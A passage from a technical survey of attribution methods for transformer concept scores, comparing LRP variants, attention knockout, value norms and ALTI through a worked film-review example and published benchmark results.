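*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with the equal-split rule. The inputs are 2, 3 and 4, and the output is their product, 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result. It then splits the intermediate result's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the final shares are 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. Both orders give the same output for every input, and in both, removing any one factor lowers the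 output by 24.

The grouping can vary in real networks too. Some models use linear attention, which omits the softmax, so they can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. You et al. trained small image classifiers with linear attention and confirmed that the two orders give different attributions. In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping. You et al. suspect that the problem extends to standard attention anyway. The film review example supports this, because adding a constant to the attention scores changed AttnLRP's result without changing the function.

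How severe the problem is also depends on the propagation rule. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) examined an older rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions. Under this rule, adding internal units that left an image model's output unchanged moved nearly all the relevance to parts of the picture unconnected to that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that specially designed rules can break invariance even where the standard ones satisfy it.

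One could treat the grouping as a fixed convention. A published model has a definite sequence of operations, so anyone who applies the same rules to it gets the same attributions, and texts can be compared fairly within that model. Nishankar and colleagues make the convention explicit for image transformers by reducing attention and related operations to four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two inputs, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. But a fixed convention doesn't show that 6, 6 and 12 is a better answer than 12, 6 and 6, and it leaves comparisons between different architectures in doubt.

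The other solution is to apply one rule to a larger block. If a single rule handles all three factors together, an equal split gives each factor 8, regardless of the order in which the network multiplies them. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients separately to whole attention layers, whole MLPs or complete transformer layers. Completeness at each block's boundary then replaces LRP's conservation. In the film review example, which has only one attention layer, this would give the integrated-gradients result of −0.53, 1.71 and 0.22, with the query held fixed as before.

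Rules for whole blocks remove the dependence on internal steps, but the user still has to decide where each block begins and ends. The user also has to choose a baseline again and compute several gradients per block. For tracing concept scores in one model, a fixed convention is probably good enough, as long as the user checks whether CP-LRP and AttnLRP agree on the words that matter.

### Later variants

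Relevance patching (RelP) combines LRP with a comparison between two prompts. Researchers often test a component by replacing its activation with the one from a different prompt, and estimate the effect by multiplying the difference in activations by a gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces this gradient with the LRP coefficient ρ. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, and can start from any number calculated from the model's output. Starting from a concept score only requires beginning the backward pass at layer L.

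Applied to token embeddings, the formula is

RelP_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ρ_j,

where x′_j is the embedding in the comparison text. Suppose the film review had said "pleasant" instead of "dreadful", with the same attention score but a value of −3 along w. The share of "dreadful" would be 0.3 × (4 − (−3)) = 2.1, exactly the difference between the two reviews' scores of 1.4 and −0.7. If the new word also changed the attention weights, the estimate would be off. RelP is also not a cheap copy of integrated gradients: Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between RelP and a related integrated-gradients method.

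Relevance can also be lost at the input. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each word embedding before the first layer, and code that multiplies only the word embedding by its gradient leaves the position vector's share out of the total. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats each input as a pair of word and position, and divides the relevance between them in proportion to their values. If an entry of the word embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2.

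Llama and most other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish and colleagues assign half of the relevance of the rotated queries and keys to the rotation. CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries or keys, so this step only works with rules that do, such as AttnLRP's. The method's final step adds up only positive relevance, which would discard evidence against a concept. For a concept score, it would be better to keep the signs and report the position's share separately, since a reviewer asking about an insult may not care where it appeared in the sentence.

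LRP is also limited in practice because libraries such as LXT need separate code for each model family. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids this by using rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for calculating gradients, but that graph omits some values LRP needs. For example, PyTorch does not store the two numbers in an addition because both derivatives are 1. When values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones that step, continues down the graph until it can recover them, and then completes the step.

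Across 15 models for text, images and audio, DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations without any model-specific code. A concept score should need no special treatment, because the dot product with w is another operation in the graph. However, working at the level of individual operations makes the result depend more on how a programmer wrote the model, as the multiplication example shows.

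The softmax remains the hardest part to handle. Edin and colleagues combine their higher-temperature softmax with the fixed divisor for normalisation and the halving of products. One could also extend the Shapley value from products to the softmax, because Shapley values always add up to the full change in the output.

If all three attention scores in the film review were zero, the head would attend equally to every word, and the concept score would be 1.67. Switching the scores to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effects gives −0.95 for "Marlowe", 0.79 for "dreadful" and −0.11 for "film". These add up to −0.27, exactly the change from 1.67 to 1.4, so there is no approximation error. However, the 1.67 still has to be assigned, and the result depends on the choice of zero as the starting score. The direct calculation also has to evaluate every subset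 of the scores, which is impossible for a long text, so a usable rule needs a shortcut.

### Scores near zero and large cancelling terms

The first step still works when the concept score s is near zero, because the starting values w_i h_i are not divided by s. But percentages of the score become useless. If one word contributes 50 and another −49.9, the score is 0.1, and the first word's share is 50,000%. The raw contributions are still informative, because they show that the text contains strong evidence in both directions.

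Deeper in the network, the plain linear rule can be unstable when an output is close to zero. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, the output is 0.01. If that output has a relevance of 1, the rule sends 500 to the first input and −499 to the second. With a starting relevance of w_i h_i, this does not normally happen, because a tiny activation also has a tiny relevance and their ratio ρ stays moderate. The altered-gradient code works with ρ directly and never divides by the output of a linear layer.

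Subtracting a reference activation μ from h makes the total easier to interpret, but it brings back the division by h_i. The starting coefficient becomes w_i(h_i − μ_i)/h_i instead of w_i, which can be very large or have the wrong sign. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, −1) and μ = (4, −2), the second coefficient changes from 0.8 to −0.8. A token that added −1.5 to the second entry of h lowered the concept score by 1.2, but would receive a share of +1.2.

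It is safer to start from w_i h_i and subtract w · μ from the total as a separate constant. In this example, the token relevances sum to 2.2, and subtracting the constant of 0.8 gives the centred score of 1.4. If the constant accounts for most of the score, using RelP to compare the text with a paired neutral version would be more informative.

Cancelling terms also magnify rounding errors. LXT's example runs the model in bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If a concept score of 1 comes from terms near 100 and −99, rounding alone could change it noticeably. Converting h to a more precise format before the dot product, as in the code above, prevents further rounding at that step but cannot recover precision the model has already lost.

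Tan and colleagues excluded cases where the two logits differed by 1 or less, partly because changing the numerical precision could shift logits by about 0.5. Concept scores have no universal unit, so this threshold does not apply to them. One can instead run the same text at two precisions and skip the attribution if the score changes by an amount comparable to its distance from the reference.

Lee and Millan Arias suggest handling cancellation differently, by dividing the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their absolute sizes. If attention adds 5 to a residual entry of −4, and the result has a relevance of 1, the epsilon rule gives 5 and −4, while the absolute version gives 0.56 and 0.44. These shares stay small and add up to 1. But the term that opposed the concept now appears to support it, which is a serious fault when the goal is to find which words raised the score.

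## Attention knockout and value norms on the same direction

CP-LRP gives "Marlowe" a share of zero and AttnLRP gives it a negative share, both without changing the model's computation. Attention knockout is an experiment that cuts the connection between two positions, reruns the model and measures how much the concept score changes.

### Cutting one connection

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For a concept score, the procedure is:

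1. Run the text once and record s.
2. Choose a source position j and one or more layers up to L.
3. Run the text again with the attention score e_tj set to −∞ in every head of those layers. The softmax then gives position j a weight of zero.
4. Record the drop, s minus the new score. A positive number means that reading from j raised the concept score.

Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the same information can cross in a neighbouring layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked bands of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking the subject of the sentence ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and they mattered in earlier layers than the subject. The width of the band is a free choice. *A Systematic Study of Small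 Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses five-layer bands and warns that the effect depends on both the band and the prompt.

A knockout at the readout position is much narrower than masking a token, because every other position can still attend to j and pass on information from it. Hiding the token completely requires blocking attention to j from *all* later positions in every layer up to L. This is close to deleting the token, except that the remaining words keep their positions. It also provides a good test of the code, because two texts that differ only at position j must then have exactly the same concept score.

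In the simplest implementation, each knockout takes a full forward pass, so a text of 2,000 tokens needs 2,000 passes for each band of layers, plus the original run. But cutting connections into the readout position changes the residual stream only at that position, so one can reuse the keys and values of all other positions and recompute just that one. All 2,000 knockouts then take roughly as much arithmetic as processing the text once more. This shortcut doesn't work for hiding a token from all later positions, because that changes every position after the token.

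### Where the freed attention goes

When the softmax gives position j no weight, the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again. For one head with a fixed query, the effect on the score follows from a short calculation. Let M_j be the average of the other positions' values along w, weighted by their attention. Then

F = A_j V_j + (1 − A_j) M_j.

After the knockout, the head's output along w is simply M_j, so the drop is

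F − M_j = A_j (V_j − M_j).

The first equation also gives V_j − F = (1 − A_j)(V_j − M_j). Substituting this into the drop gives

F − M_j = A_j (V_j − F) / (1 − A_j).

The numerator is the attention-score gradient, which measures the slope at the current attention weights. Knockout instead sets the token's weight to zero, and dividing by 1 − A_j accounts exactly for the difference. For a token with 1% of the attention, the gradient and the knockout effect are almost equal. "Marlowe" has 50%, so its knockout effect is twice its gradient.

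Setting A_j to zero *after* the softmax gives a different answer from knockout because it leaves the other weights unchanged. The drop is then the direct contribution A_j V_j. Zeroing the position's value vector has the same result. Geva and colleagues describe this as equivalent to their knockout, but while it blocks the same information, it leaves out the effect of the redistributed attention.

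*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) sets both the key and the value of a position to zero. A zero key gives an attention score of 0, not −∞, so the position still receives some attention but adds nothing to the attention output. In the film review, a score of 0 would leave "Marlowe" with a sixth of the attention.

| Source token | Score gradient | Knockout | Weight zeroed after softmax | Key and value zeroed |
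|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | −0.70 | −1.40 | 0 | −0.93 |
| dreadful | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| film | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Blocking attention to "Marlowe" before the softmax raises the weights of "dreadful" and "film" to 0.6 and 0.4, and doubles the concept score from 1.4 to 2.8. All the interventions show that "dreadful" supports the concept, but the results for "film" depend on where the block is applied. Blocking "film" after the softmax lowers the score by 0.2, while blocking it before the softmax raises the score by 0.1 because its weight is redistributed to the other words. A paper that reports "blocking attention" to a word should therefore state whether the block comes before or after the softmax.

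The version with zeroed keys also gives a different result if every attention score goes up by the same amount, even though the model's output stays the same, a weakness it shares with AttnLRP. A true knockout doesn't have this problem. It is also unaffected by a bias added to every value, because the bias cancels in V_j − M_j.

Knockout also solves the saturation problem. The insult receives 99.3% of one head's attention, so the gradient with respect to its attention score is just 0.03. Knocking out that attention has an effect of 3.97, which is the head's whole output along w.

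Blocking one copy of a repeated word can understate the effect of the copies together. In the text with two copies of an insult, each with a weight of 0.45, blocking one copy lowers the head's output of 3.6 by only 0.33, because most of the freed attention goes to the other copy. Blocking both removes all 3.6. For a set of positions, the formula adds their score gradients and divides by one minus their combined weight, which here gives 0.36 / 0.1 = 3.6. Finding the source of a toxicity score therefore involves blocking repeated or related words together as well as separately.

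The identity is exact for a single layer if the score is read directly after it, and the results of its heads can be summed. The stored weights and values are then enough, and no second run is needed. If the block covers several layers, or an MLP lies between the head and the readout, the later computation changes too, and only a rerun gives the right number.

### Unnatural activations and backup routes

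The redistribution can put a head in a state that it never reaches on real text. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a punctuation mark with a value of zero and 10% to an insult with V = 4, so it contributes 0.4 to the concept score. Blocking the punctuation mark sends all the attention to the insult, and the contribution rises to 4. Later layers then receive an output from this head that is ten times its usual size along w. The knockout effect of −3.6 correctly shows that the punctuation mark was reducing the head's contribution, but a reviewer could easily misread it as strong evidence against toxicity.

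Control experiments help separate such side effects from the loss of information. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers, because a knockout alters the computation and not the input. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests heads that seem to link an identity to a cultural item. It compares blocking the associated identity with blocking an unrelated one, and repeats the knockout in random heads from the same layers. For a concept score, the control positions should also receive about as much attention as the position of interest, since the amount of redistributed attention depends on A_j.

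A more common problem is that a knockout has no effect because the information took another route. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* with models that judge whether a request is safe given an image. For a picture of a cliff edge, for example, they asked either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" They computed the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" for each question, then measured the gap between the two results.

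Blocking the final token from attending to the changed word left at least 92% of the gap, even with the block in all layers at once. This result alone understates the importance of the word, which decided the answer, because the text after it had already picked up the information. Blocking the final token from attending to that text instead left only 18% to 51% of the gap, and blocking both left 12% to 20%.

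The harassment report has the same structure. Stopping "platform" from attending to the insult would change little, because the toxicity arrives through the closing quotation mark. Stopping it from attending to the quotation mark would lower the score, but would attribute the toxicity to a punctuation mark. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) therefore describes a knockout at the final token as measuring how much that token reads a word *directly*, beyond what reaches it through the positions in between. Measuring the insult's total effect requires blocking every later position from attending to it.

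Blocking attention too late causes the same false negative. In the language-switching model, a hidden trigger phrase makes the output change language. Blocking attention to the trigger in the late layers alone had no effect, because attention had already copied the signal elsewhere by layer 17. The signal weakened only as the block extended back towards that layer.

Later layers might also restore what an intervention removes. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) replaced activations in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, with activations from a prompt whose passage was in a different language, and measured how strongly the later layers represented the new language. A replacement at layer 33 left no detectable trace, a replacement at layer 36 kept about half its effect, and the effect levelled off at its maximum for replacements from layer 39 onwards. Mazaheri favours the explanation that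 attention recovered the old language from the original passage, but the experiment did not rule out others, such as overwriting. If such recovery is common, a knockout far below the readout layer will understate a contribution. Recording the concept score at several layers after the block, not only at layer L, would show whether the signal disappears and then returns.

### Knockouts measured inside the model

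Most knockout experiments measure the model's output, but several have measured something closer to a concept score.

Geva and colleagues checked whether an attention layer's output at the last position, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, ranked the eventual answer above every other token. This compares the output's scores along many directions, one for each token. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer ranked the answer first for 68.2% of the queries. The figure fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 37.7% when it could not attend to only the subject's final token. For a name that the tokenizer splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", most of the knockout's effect would therefore come from blocking "nea", because the model has gathered information about the whole name there.

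*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) is the closest match to a concept target. In it, Luo, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a model's answer to a factual question was false. For a probe at layer k, they stopped every later position from attending to the question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in layers 1 to k. They describe this as setting the attention weights to zero, which, taken literally, would not redistribute the attention to other positions. The experiment covered 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets.

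The probe's output changed substantially for some answers but hardly changed at any layer for others, so in those cases the probe must have relied on the answer itself. Blocking randomly chosen question words had a negligible effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that truthfulness signals reach the probe by two pathways.

The knockout results alone are weak evidence for two pathways, because Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by whether the knockout flipped the probe's prediction. The group with flipped predictions was bound to show larger changes. A small change can also flip the prediction for an answer that was already close to the threshold, so the groups partly reflect the probe's initial confidence. Recording the change in the probe's score would avoid these problems.

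The paper's other tests are more convincing. Removing the question altogether changed the probe's output for the first group but not the second. A separate probe could also predict an answer's group from the unmodified activations, with AUROCs of 75% to 93% in the three models reported. For a reviewer, this means the same truthfulness score can come from the question in one conversation and from the wording of the answer in another.

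A probe's accuracy can also serve as the target. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines transformers that make predictions from tables of data. It removes a whole layer instead of single connections and applies probes trained on the intact model. Across 49 datasets, removing layer 9 lowered the average accuracy of the probe there from 0.780 to 0.451. Two layers later, the drop was much smaller, from 0.602 to 0.515. A drop in a fixed probe's accuracy could mean that the information has vanished or that it has moved to another direction. Similarly, a drop in the concept score w · h after a knockout shows only that less of the signal lies along w.

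Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used probes to label each patch of an image inside a language model. In images where the probes mistook some ceiling patches for sky, Wu and colleagues blocked all attention to the patches labelled "sky", and the remaining errors disappeared in earlier layers than usual. When they blocked attention to the patches correctly labelled "ceiling", the errors persisted into later layers. They infer that the "sky" patches had been reinforcing the mistake. Under the formula for one head, those patches could also have contributed nothing and merely taken attention away from the ceiling patches, as "Marlowe" does from "dreadful". Zeroing their weights after the softmax would distinguish between the two explanations. The evidence is also mostly visual and comes from selected images.

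### The length of what a position sends

Norm-based attribution scores source position j by the length of the vector that the head copies from it:

‖u_tj‖ = A_j ‖W_O v_j‖.

In BERT, attention heads tend to give separators and punctuation the most weight when those tokens' value vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector length for the separator token, −0.34 for the marker at the start of the text, and −0.06 for ordinary words. A head seems to put its attention on such tokens when it has nothing to copy.

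In this case, value norms are better than knockout for identifying which words *supplied* a concept. The punctuation mark receives 90% of the attention but has a value of zero, so its norm is correctly zero, even though blocking it changes the score by −3.6.

The film review exposes the weakness of norms. The copied vectors are (0, 3) for "Marlowe", (1.2, 0) for "dreadful" and (0.2, 0.2) for "film":

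| Source token | Attention weight | Norm | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| dreadful | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 |

"Marlowe" ranks first although it contributes nothing along w. Its vector is long because it contains a lot of information about something else. This is likely to happen often with names, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words have longer value vectors in BERT. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its average vector length was 0.75. An unusual name could therefore outrank a common insult for any concept.

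A norm is also never negative, so evidence against the concept looks the same as evidence for it. Nor do the norms sum to the length of the head's output, which is 3.49, while the three in the table total 4.48.

The remedy is to replace the length with a dot product. If θ is the angle between the copied vector and w, then

w · u_tj = ‖w‖ ‖u_tj‖ cos θ.

The left-hand side is the direct contribution. Projecting onto w keeps the advantage of norms, since a short vector still gets a small value, and also shows whether the vector points toward or away from the target direction.

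Norms have one good use, which is ruling out positions. By the same equation, if w has length one, the norm is the largest direct contribution that a position could make to *any* concept. A system that monitors dozens of concepts could therefore compute the norms once and ignore every position whose norm is tiny. A large norm is only weak evidence that a position contributes to a particular concept, because in a space with 2,304 dimensions, a vector's component along a randomly chosen direction is typically only about 2% of its length.

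### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

Norms, like direct contributions, trace back only as far as source positions. ALTI, a 2022 method by Javier Ferrando and others, extends the idea back to the input tokens. In each layer, it measures how close each copied vector is to the full output at the receiving position, including the part that the residual stream carries forward. The score is the output's L1 norm minus its L1 distance from the copied vector, with negative results set to zero. ALTI then rescales the scores at each receiving position to add up to 1 and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as attention rollout does.

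In the film review, the output is (1.4, 3.2), with a length of 4.6 by this measure. Its distance from the vector for "Marlowe" is 1.6, so "Marlowe" scores 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0. "Dreadful" scores 1.2 and "film" 0.4. After rescaling, "Marlowe" gets 65%, "dreadful" 26% and "film" 9%. ALTI measures how much each token contributes to a residual vector, regardless of the target.

ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), extends ALTI to a target, the logit of a chosen token. It takes the vector that each attention layer copies from each source position to the final position, and projects it onto the token's unembedding vector to get that source position's contribution to the logit. It then divides each contribution among the input tokens according to the ALTI matrix of the layers below. In the paper's example, two source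 positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6.

For a concept score, w replaces the unembedding vector, and the sum over layers stops at L. With only one layer, there is no mixing to undo, so ALTI-Logit gives the direct contributions of 0, 1.2 and 0.2.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on grammatical choices such as "has" or "have", where the word that determines the answer is known. Tracing contributions back through the ALTI matrices helped most when that word was far from the verb, as expected if information travels in several steps. The method requires a custom second forward pass, which Arras and colleagues had to adapt for Llama models.

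ALTI-Logit is weak for concept scores because it uses the target only in the last step. In the harassment report, a head in layer 20 copies 0.5 of toxicity from the closing quotation mark. Suppose the insult accounts for 40% of the vector at the quotation mark, and the rest concerns grammar and position. The insult may have supplied all of the toxicity, but ALTI-Logit would give it only 0.2 and spread the other 0.3 over tokens that contain no toxicity, because the ALTI matrix measures overall size rather than toxicity. The fix is to project the earlier step too, onto w′, the direction that the layer 20 head converts into w. CP-LRP does this automatically at every layer.

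## How far the methods agree

The film review gives the following results. Methods with identical results share a row.

| Method | Marlowe | dreadful | film | Total | What it holds fixed or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Ignores values and w |
| ALTI | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1.00 | Attention fixed, ignores w |
| Value norm | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 4.48 | Attention fixed, ignores w |
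| LeGrad | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | Ignores the size of the attention weights |
| Direct contribution, attention times gradient, ALTI-Logit, CP-LRP, weight zeroed after softmax | 0 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | Attention fixed |
| RelP, compared with "pleasant" | 0 | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 | Attention fixed |
| AttnLRP | −0.28 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.54 | Nothing fixed, but halves every product |
| Integrated gradients | −0.53 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 1.40 | Query fixed |
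| Gradient times input | −1.13 | 2.06 | 0.14 | 1.07 | Query fixed |
| Attention-score gradient | −0.70 | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0 | Values fixed |
| Key and value zeroed | −0.93 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Query and other tokens fixed |
| Knockout | −1.40 | 1.11 | −0.10 | −0.39 | Values and other attention scores fixed |

AttnLRP's total includes −0.08 for the readout token's query.

Only the methods that ignore w rank "Marlowe" first. The methods that use w give it zero when the attention weights are fixed and a negative share when they can change.

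*WISH* (2026), which concerns models that combine images and text, separates the effect of a knockout into the loss of what the head copied from the blocked position and the gain from giving that attention to the remaining positions. Blocking "dreadful" removes 1.20 from the concept score and adds 0.09, a net drop of 1.11. Blocking "film" removes 0.20 and adds 0.30, so the score rises. A token's direct contribution is the loss alone. In a deeper model, the same formula uses the gradient with respect to each attention weight in place of V_j, which makes it a first-order estimate. The target in *WISH* is a logit computed from one layer's output.

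The other methods that let attention change disagree mainly because they change it by different amounts. The attention-score gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and knockout removes a token's attention entirely. Integrated gradients averages the effect over its path, and AttnLRP gives the effect a quarter of the weight that gradient times input does.

Despite these differences, every method that uses w ranks "dreadful" first, and none ranks "Marlowe" above "film". A deletion test depends only on this order. One common version removes tokens from most to least important, then in reverse order, and subtracts the first run's average target from the second's. Removing "dreadful" and then "film" by knockout leaves concept scores of 0.29 and 0. Removing "Marlowe" and then "film" leaves 2.8 and 4. The deletion score is therefore 3.40 − 0.14 = 3.26 for CP-LRP, AttnLRP and integrated gradients,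 and −1.15 for value norms.

### Leave-one-out and deletion in BERT

You et al. compared attributions with leave-one-out scores in two BERT sentiment classifiers, one for single sentences (SST) and one for full film reviews (IMDB). They attributed the logit of the predicted class rather than a concept score. They removed each token with the attention mask so that no other position could attend to it, which is the complete form of knockout because it blocks every route out of the token. For each text, they calculated the correlation between the attributions and the leave-one-out scores across tokens, and they averaged these correlations over texts.

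| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP is much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP is, but AttnLRP has a slightly higher deletion score. The two halves of the deletion test help explain this. With the most important words deleted first, the average logit was 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for CP-LRP, so AttnLRP was better at finding the words that supported the prediction. With the least important words deleted first, it was 0.88 for AttnLRP and 1.00 for CP-LRP, so CP-LRP was better at finding words that had little effect on the prediction.

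The two tests also measure different things. Leave-one-out removes one word from the intact text, while a deletion test keeps removing words from a text that already lacks others. Suppose a toxicity score is 10 if at least one of two insults is present, and a separate rude word adds 1. Removing either insult alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out ranks the rude word first. After two removals in that order, the score is still 10, whereas removing the two insults first would have lowered it to 1.

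This is probably why leave-one-out does poorly on the deletion test. Its score on IMDB is less than half that of either LRP method, so a method could match leave-one-out perfectly and still score lower than both.

The gap between 0.83 and 0.79 is also too small to mean much. You et al. tried mixtures that used CP-LRP's attention rule in some layers and AttnLRP's in others, and the SST deletion scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.98. The highest-scoring mixture used AttnLRP's rule in the first layer only. CP-LRP throughout scored 0.79, although it had the same correlation with leave-one-out as that mixture (0.52).

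Using CP-LRP's rule only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while using it only in layers 1 to 6 raised it to 0.29. This may be the most useful result for a concept score, because a score measured after layer 6 doesn't depend on the later layers, so CP-LRP's advantage could be much smaller there. However, the errors in AttnLRP's rule might depend on how close a layer is to the target rather than on its number, in which case the advantage would remain.

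The film review does not reproduce the BERT ranking. With only three tokens, the correlation with knockout is 0.93 for CP-LRP and 0.98 for both AttnLRP and integrated gradients. The differences between the methods in BERT must therefore come from something this example lacks, such as many layers or many tokens.

The near-zero correlations for integrated gradients might partly be because You and colleagues rescaled each text's attributions to add up to 1. If they divided by the signed total, a negative total would reverse all the signs. The knockout effects in the film review add up to −0.39, so this step would turn CP-LRP's correlation of 0.93 into −0.93. Integrated gradients has a negative total whenever the text's logit is lower than the baseline's. Not rescaling would be safer for concept scores, which often have no natural zero.

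### Deletion tests on larger language models

Achtibat and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for AttnLRP in 2024. They ran deletion tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, using IMDB sentiment and next-word prediction on Wikipedia, again with logits as the targets.

| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
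| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |

AtMan is the closest of these methods to knockout, because it suppresses attention to tokens and measures how the output changes. On IMDB, its ranking was no better than a random one. This fits the BERT results, since the verdict usually appears several times in a long review and losing one instance hardly matters. However, AtMan was at some disadvantage because it used the softmax output while the other methods used logits.

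*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Its method carries the unembedding vector of the correct answer back through the network to the token embeddings. This attributes a logit, but starting from w instead would attribute the concept score. By default, the method gives the value path a weight of one half and the query and key paths a quarter each. AttnLRP's repeated halving produces the same weights, so the two methods would agree exactly on the film review.

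Jantsch and colleagues then varied how relevance is split between paths. At one extreme, all of it passes through the values, as in CP-LRP, and through the ungated half of each MLP. At the other, all of it passes through the queries, keys and gates. For finding important tokens in factual prompts, putting 50% to 70% of the weight on the values and the ungated half worked best. AttnLRP's setting is at the low end of that range and CP-LRP's is above it, so which method is better may depend on the task, and a setting between them could beat both.

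Their main test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced token embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct answer. The score is the average probability when only the top tokens remain minus the average when only those tokens are missing, in percentage points.

| Method | Factual prompts | Question answering | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
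| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Average attention beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, although it ignores the target. This is less surprising for a next-token target than it would be for a concept score. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so whatever that position attends to is likely to matter for the prediction. But average attention would rank the words identically for toxicity, sentiment and truthfulness scores measured at that same position.

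### When the responsible word is known

Removing words can produce unnatural text, so another approach uses sentences where grammar determines which word should matter. Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, and located each subject with an automatic parser. The target was the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens.

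| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% |
| Length of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random order | 8% | 28% | 24% |

The best method depends on the model. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and the same was true for larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The MLPs may be the cause, because Llama's multiply two vectors together and GPT-2's do not. In question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP's top token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. They suggested that the gap came from the extra nonlinear steps in Mixtral's MLPs and expert layers. In Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%.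 If the MLPs are the cause, CP-LRP's fixed attention weights may not be its main weakness in Llama.

The methods were better at ranking the subject highly than at assigning it most of the relevance. Even the best combination of method and model gave it only 41% of the positive relevance. Some of the rest may be legitimate, since other words can also indicate whether a verb should be plural. Still, a reviewer should trust the order of the top few words more than a claim that one word accounts for 40% of the toxicity.

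Labeling mistakes can also distort such a test. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues always marked the first subject in the sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. They scored each sentence as 1 divided by the subject's rank and reported an average of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small. Arras and colleagues used the correct subjects and got 0.81.

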